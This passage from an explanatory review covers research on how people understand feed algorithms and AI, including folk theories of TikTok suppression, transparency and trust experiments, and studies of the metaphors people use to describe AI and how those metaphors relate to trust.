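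Alternatively, the factors may be groups of momentary impressions. Suppose someone sees an eerily accurate advertisement on Monday and rates both "spy" and "stalker" highly, but by Friday she has forgotten it and rates both low. If everyone's ratings changed like this, the two metaphors would still rise and fall together, and the same factor would appear in every survey even though no one held a stable belief.

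Researchers would have to ask the same people for ratings several months apart to decide between these readings. For now the first seems more likely, because DeVito's participants judged new changes based on a platform's whole history, which would be unlikely if their impressions faded in a week. But platform spirit is only similar to the four theories, and people's sense of it also shifted after a bad enough change.

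### Theories about who gets seen

Some users believe that a feed treats people differently depending on their social group. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States. They believed the algorithm suppresses content related to marginalized groups, such as those defined by race, body size, disability, class or LGBTQ identity. The researchers named this the Identity Strainer Theory. Participants acted on this belief, alone and together, to resist the suppression.

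Parfaite (2024), in *‘Filtered Out’ but Not Forgotten*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation on Black TikTok users, objects that the strainer theory neglects how the people it describes as filtered out use the app. Some quietly try to influence what the app recommends, some run tests to find its biases, and others mostly stay watchful. Users who saw being Black as central to their identity tended to see the algorithm as both responsive and insensitive. *We’re not all construction workers* (2024) describes a similar mixture among Latinx users, who built affirming feeds but kept seeing stereotypes and violent content in them.

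The four theories can account for the mixture, since one person can score high on both the rational assistant and the unwanted observer. They account less well for the belief itself, because each describes how a system treats its user, while the strainer theory compares how it treats different users. A corporate black box might hide Black creators for profit, but someone can believe in the black box without believing that. "Bouncer" would be a natural metaphor for this idea, but, like "lottery" in the earlier example, it would not have formed a factor on its own. The 2017 News Feed may also have prompted the idea less often than TikTok does, because it relied heavily on posts from friends, whereas TikTok mostly shows videos by strangers.

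Users usually have poor evidence for such beliefs, whether or not they are true. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite a US survey in which users most often diagnosed their own shadowbans from a drop in engagement. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour for most of April 2026. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent, one political side seemed to reach far fewer people, relative to its followers, than the other. But hourly readings of one video are largely repeats, and the videos came from only 67 accounts. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared accounts instead, the gap disappeared. A creator who compares two of her own videos has much less data. The audit tested political stance, however, so it doesn't refute the strainer theory. Ungless, Markl and Ross, in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised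 Identities*, also note that journalists have uncovered biases in both automatic censorship and human moderation.

How people want to respond to a problem is associated with what they believe caused it, whether or not they are right. Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Making Sense of Audience Change*, studied comments on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, where users thought that a new World Cup channel was bringing in men. In the 70 comments that gave both a cause and a response, users who blamed the algorithm mostly favored technical ways of keeping groups apart, while those who blamed people more often favored enforcing or teaching norms. The association was strong, at 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the comments cannot show whether the explanation or the preferred remedy came first.

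### Helping users or steering them

DeVito and colleagues wanted platforms to give people more accessible information about how feeds work. DeVito later added that companies should explain why they make a change, keep a central record of changes, and visibly change the interface when they make a hidden change to the algorithm, so that people notice. Better controls might help more than better explanations. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found by experiment that marking a video "Not Interested", an option buried in the interface, is the most effective explicit way to stop TikTok from showing unwanted content.

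The 2018 paper more ambitiously proposes that platforms use activity logs and machine learning to spot the pitfalls of particular folk theories, then point users to features that would help them. The researchers' 2016 grant from the National Science Foundation was partly for models that infer a user's idea of a platform and let the user reflect on it.

The paper warns that being open about how a feed works risks gaming and manipulation. Inferring people's theories is also risky, because a company could exploit a mistaken theory as easily as correct it. If it knew that a woman comments on her sister's posts only to keep seeing them, it could tell her that she doesn't need to, or send her reminders to comment.

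A company can also plant a theory, since most people rely on evidence from the platform itself. P11 concluded that Facebook ranks posts by their content because each post had a button for seeing less content like it. P11 would have reached the same conclusion if the button did nothing, and it would take controlled experiments like those of Kaplan and colleagues to show that it did nothing.

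## Metaphors and trust in dating systems, recommendations and AI

Someone who presses a button because she believes its label is trusting the platform. Trust in an automated system is a confident expectation that the system will not take advantage of the person relying on it when it could. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), borrows a definition of this kind from research on online trust. Trust requires this risk, so a shopper who can redo a sum in her head does not have to trust the cash register.

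Users can seldom check how a feed, a dating site or a chatbot produces its results. The proposed link between metaphors and trust is that they judge the system by what they take it to be. One person sees a dating algorithm as a matchmaker and expects it to serve her, while another sees it as a slot machine and expects it to take her money, though neither has seen its code. If they are only guessing, one might expect a good explanation of how the system works to remove the need to guess and raise their trust.

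### Explaining a grade

Kizilcec's experiment shows that transparency does not always increase trust. The idea for the experiment came from a university class whose students complained that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, which comforted the students, but they were upset again when the instructor announced the original grades along with the corrected ones.

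Kizilcec reproduced this with 103 people taking an online course. Each wrote an essay, graded it, and received a grade that an algorithm had computed from several classmates' grades, correcting for harsh and lenient graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 39 people to see only their grade, 34 to also read a short explanation of the correction, and 30 to see the grade, the explanation, and the classmates' raw grades and adjustments. Everyone then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted people as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points above the grade they received.

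| What people saw | Average trust, not disappointed | Average trust, disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and raw grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The amount of information made no overall difference to trust. But disappointed participants trusted the system about as much as everyone else did if they had read the explanation alone, and much less if they had seen only the grade or all the numbers.

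These groups were small. Judging from the reported statistics, about 20 disappointed people saw only the grade and about 15 saw everything. Kizilcec compared disappointed people with the others in each group, but did not compare disappointed people across groups. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the loss of trust from adding the raw grades just reaches conventional statistical significance, while the gain from the short explanation just misses it. The trust score also includes people's understanding of the system, so if the raw grades merely confused them, that alone would have lowered the score.

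The short explanation included the phrase "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which can't have meant much to most people. But they also learned from it that the procedure adjusts for easy and harsh graders. They came away knowing little about the calculation but believing it was meant to treat them fairly, and Kizilcec thinks this description may have been necessary for the effect. The raw grades gave people grounds to dispute the result. On this reading, a belief about the system's character did more for trust than details of its mechanism, though one small experiment cannot establish that.

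### Dating, career advice and TikTok

Hancock later applied the metaphor method to online dating. In *Folk Theories of Online Dating*, Huang, Hancock and Tong (2022) ran two mixed-methods studies, using metaphors to explore how people understand traditional dating, online dating and the algorithms behind dating platforms. Separating these three avoids the 2017 study's mismatch between a feature and a whole service. Someone who calls online dating a lottery may believe that the algorithm pairs people at random, or that love in general is random. Their metaphor for traditional dating would help show which they mean.

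French's 2018 dissertation examined how accepting an algorithm's judgment of them affects people. As Petro (2020) describes in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, French gave women randomly generated career recommendations but led them to believe that these were based on all of their Facebook data. The recommendations influenced how the women saw themselves, most strongly when a woman attributed the recommendation to something in herself, such as her interests or values, rather than to advertisers' inferences or chance.

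Because the recommendations were random, the women cannot have been responding to anything their Facebook data revealed. The finding about attributions is harder to interpret. A woman who already partly sees herself as a manager has more reason to think that the recommendation "manager" came from something in her, and she may also be easier to persuade. French called such systems algorithmic mirrors because they infer people's traits from their online activity and show them the result as personalization, but the women in her experiment saw themselves in random recommendations.

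Petro tried to extend the result to unflattering messages. Participants supplied their Instagram data and then saw an advertisement for a fitness app, with a caption that either encouraged them or implied that they were lazy. Petro told some of them that the advertisement was personalized and others that it was not. Among those who saw the insulting caption, people told the advertisement was personalized rated their appearance at 2.01 on average, compared with 2.62 for the rest. Among those who saw the encouraging caption, being told this made almost no difference.

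This is weak support for French. People who saw no advertisement averaged 2.35, and none of the four other groups differed significantly from them. The group with the lowest rating also had lower self-esteem in general, although the difference remained when Petro adjusted for that. Worse, people who were told that the insulting advertisement was personalized were no more likely to believe it was than people who were told it was not. Petro also did not find the effect of attributions that French reported in the main analysis.

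Both experiments concern a single message, but a feed shows people thousands. For *The Algorithmic Crystal* (2022), Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues, including Hancock, asked 24 students in California who used TikTok how they saw themselves in their feeds. Most believed that the algorithm learned who they were from what they watched, and they had a higher opinion of it when it reflected many of their interests and kept up as these changed. One was sick of Instagram's Explore page because it still showed her posts about Disney, an interest she had outgrown. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced French's mirror metaphor with a crystal, which has many facets that its owner can polish. One white participant, for example, noticed that she was seeing mostly white people and began to "like" videos by Black creators.

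The interviewers also asked participants to describe the algorithm as if it were a person, which is effectively a way of eliciting metaphors. The answers described very similar behavior but very different motives. Two participants called it a people-pleaser, and one of them thought of it as someone obedient who likes to accommodate you. A third said it gives people whatever they want, but only to keep them on the app and "not let you go". A fourth compared it to someone who changes personality with everybody they meet. The obedient people-pleaser resembles French and Hancock's rational assistant, while keeping people on the app is the sort of motive that their corporate black box implies.

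Lee and colleagues report that participants tended to describe the algorithm in human terms, but the question encouraged them to do so. There is stronger evidence that participants believed the feed reflects the user, since they expressed this belief in many ways. The Conversation's *Teens see social media algorithms as accurate reflections of themselves, study finds* describes interviews with younger users, aged 13 to 17, who also saw personalized content as a reliable image of themselves. French's use of random recommendations is a reason not to treat such reports as evidence that the image is accurate.

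### Twenty metaphors for AI

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of how people see AI in general. The researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through the survey platform Prolific, about a thousand a month, and collected 12 months of data between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like..." and gave a reason. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same question. They ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors.

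Cheng and colleagues do not cite French and Hancock's 2017 paper in their AI study, but Hancock co-authored both and both use metaphors. Angela Lee, a joint first author of the AI study, also worked on the TikTok interviews.

To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A clustering program then put about 80% of the answers into 50 groups. The researchers merged these by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors" and assigned each leftover answer to the nearest one if it was close enough. The most common were a tool and a brain, with 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Fifty-seven people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief.

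French and Hancock's factor analysis grouped metaphors that the same people rated alike. The newer method groups answers that mean similar things, regardless of who gave them. It would put "butler" and "secretary" together even if everyone who liked one disliked the other. Because each person gives only one metaphor, the method cannot show which beliefs the same person tends to hold, such as whether people who see AI as an assistant also see it as a spy.

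In return, it shows how common each metaphor is, which factor analysis cannot do. People also answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and the reasons they gave help separate those who mean different things by the same word. The number 20, like the number four, depends on the researchers' choices, since they decided which of the 50 groups to merge. For instance, they merged "a chef combining ingredients" with "stringing together ideas" to make a "synthesizer".

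None of the 20 metaphors clearly corresponds to the unwanted observer or the corporate black box. People may have been less suspicious of chatbots than of feeds, but the question may also explain the difference. Participants had to find a metaphor for how AI works, which does not draw attention to who owns it or what it records.

### How to score a metaphor

Cheng and colleagues then scored each answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. Psychologists regard warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on it) as the main dimensions on which people judge one another. Like Osgood's scales, these are semantic dimensions, but here software rates the answers.

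Take the answer "AI is a teacher". For human-likeness, the software removes "AI" and asks a language model how probable various words are in the gap. Suppose that "he" and "she" together get a probability of 0.70 and "it" gets 0.07 (the numbers are invented). The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

log(0.70 / 0.07) = log 10 ≈ 2.3

A metaphor counts as human-like if its score is above zero, as it is for "teacher". For "AI is a library", the model would presumably assign "it" the higher probability, making the ratio less than one and the score negative. The researchers kept only the sign of each score, so they report the share of metaphors that are human-like, not how human-like each one is.

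To measure warmth, the software averages the number lists of words that people associate with warmth, does the same for words associated with coldness, and subtracts the second average from the first. This gives a direction from cold to warm in the space of meanings. The answer's warmth score, which lies between −1 and 1, is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the answer's list. If each list had two numbers instead of 768, the warm words might average (0.8, 0.3) and the cold ones (0.2, 0.3), so the direction would be (0.6, 0). If "AI is a teacher" had the list (0.3, 0.4), its warmth score would be 0.18 / (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6. The software scores competence the same way, using different words.

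The method works poorly on irony. Among the examples Cheng and colleagues print, "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" both have positive warmth scores. Such errors matter less in an average over thousands of answers, as long as they are not all in the same direction. But the scores are not a reliable measure of any one person's view.

During the study, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. The percentages for warmth and competence are less exact than they sound, because on a scale from −1 to 1, a small move from 0.10 to 0.14 is a rise of 40%.

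Different people also answered each month. The participants listed were 74% white in the first month and 56% white in February 2024. White participants gave fewer human-like metaphors than others, so this change might explain some of the increase. It is unlikely to explain much, because even a gap of ten percentage points between white and other participants would move the overall share by less than two percentage points. The direction of the trend is probably real, at least for people who answer surveys on Prolific.

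### Does the metaphor produce the trust?

After giving their metaphor, participants rated how much they agreed that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe and secure to use. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score and used a three-step regression to predict it. Demographics, use of AI tools and the date explained 12% of the variance in participants' trust scores. Adding the 20 dominant metaphors explained another 3 percentage points, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence explained 6 more, for a total of 21%.

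The 3 and the 6 do not measure how important each set is, because the sets overlap. Much of what distinguishes "friend" from "search engine" is its warmth, so whichever set enters the regression first accounts for the variation in trust that both could explain. "Assistant", "friend", "teacher" and "library" all predicted trust when only the metaphors were in the regression, and they seem to do so through their warmth and competence. After the warmth and competence scores were added, "thief" still predicted low trust, and "brain" and "god" still predicted high trust.

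Human-likeness alone is a poor predictor of trust. Women gave more human-like metaphors for AI than men did but trusted it less, and their metaphors conveyed less warmth and competence. Trust appears to depend more on what people think a system intends and how capable they think it is than on whether they picture it as human. This is consistent with TikTok users agreeing about the algorithm's behavior but differing over its motives.

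None of this shows that metaphors cause trust. Cheng and colleagues questioned each person once, so trust could equally shape the metaphors people choose. A person who distrusts AI because it got her bank's phone number wrong is unlikely to call it a wise old friend. The order of the questions could also have created part of the association, because someone who has just written that AI is a thief may feel obliged to be consistent when asked a minute later whether it is safe. The researchers acknowledge both problems but do not think the second undermines their findings.

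Agreeing that AI is accurate is close to calling it competent, and agreeing that it benefits most people is close to calling it warm. The regression may therefore partly show that people express the same opinion in metaphors and on rating scales. If so, metaphors would be a good way to measure trust, but the result wouldn't show that they create it.

An experiment can separate the two by assigning people metaphors at random. Experiments outside technology suggest that this can work. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to favor rehabilitation over punishment when crime was described as a virus infecting a city rather than a beast preying on it. For AI, a 2020 paper by Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues treats metaphors as a source of expectations. They gave people a conversational agent under different metaphorical descriptions. Human operators who did not know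 the description secretly wrote the replies, so the agent performed equally well under every description. Before using an agent, people were more attracted to those whose metaphors implied high competence, but afterward they rated the agent better if its metaphor had implied low competence.

Competence predicts trust in the survey, although users in the experiment preferred a modest description. This may be because the survey asked about AI in general, as people might judge a product before buying it, while users in the experiment compared what they got with what the metaphor had led them to expect. Kizilcec's disappointed students had also compared their grades with what they expected.

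It also complicates the advice that Cheng and colleagues give to designers. They worry that warm, human-like metaphors encourage people to rely on AI too much, and suggest that "tool" may describe it more accurately than "genie" or "god". If the experiment is a guide, calling a system a "tool" would attract fewer people, but those who tried it might be more pleased with it and could end up trusting it more.
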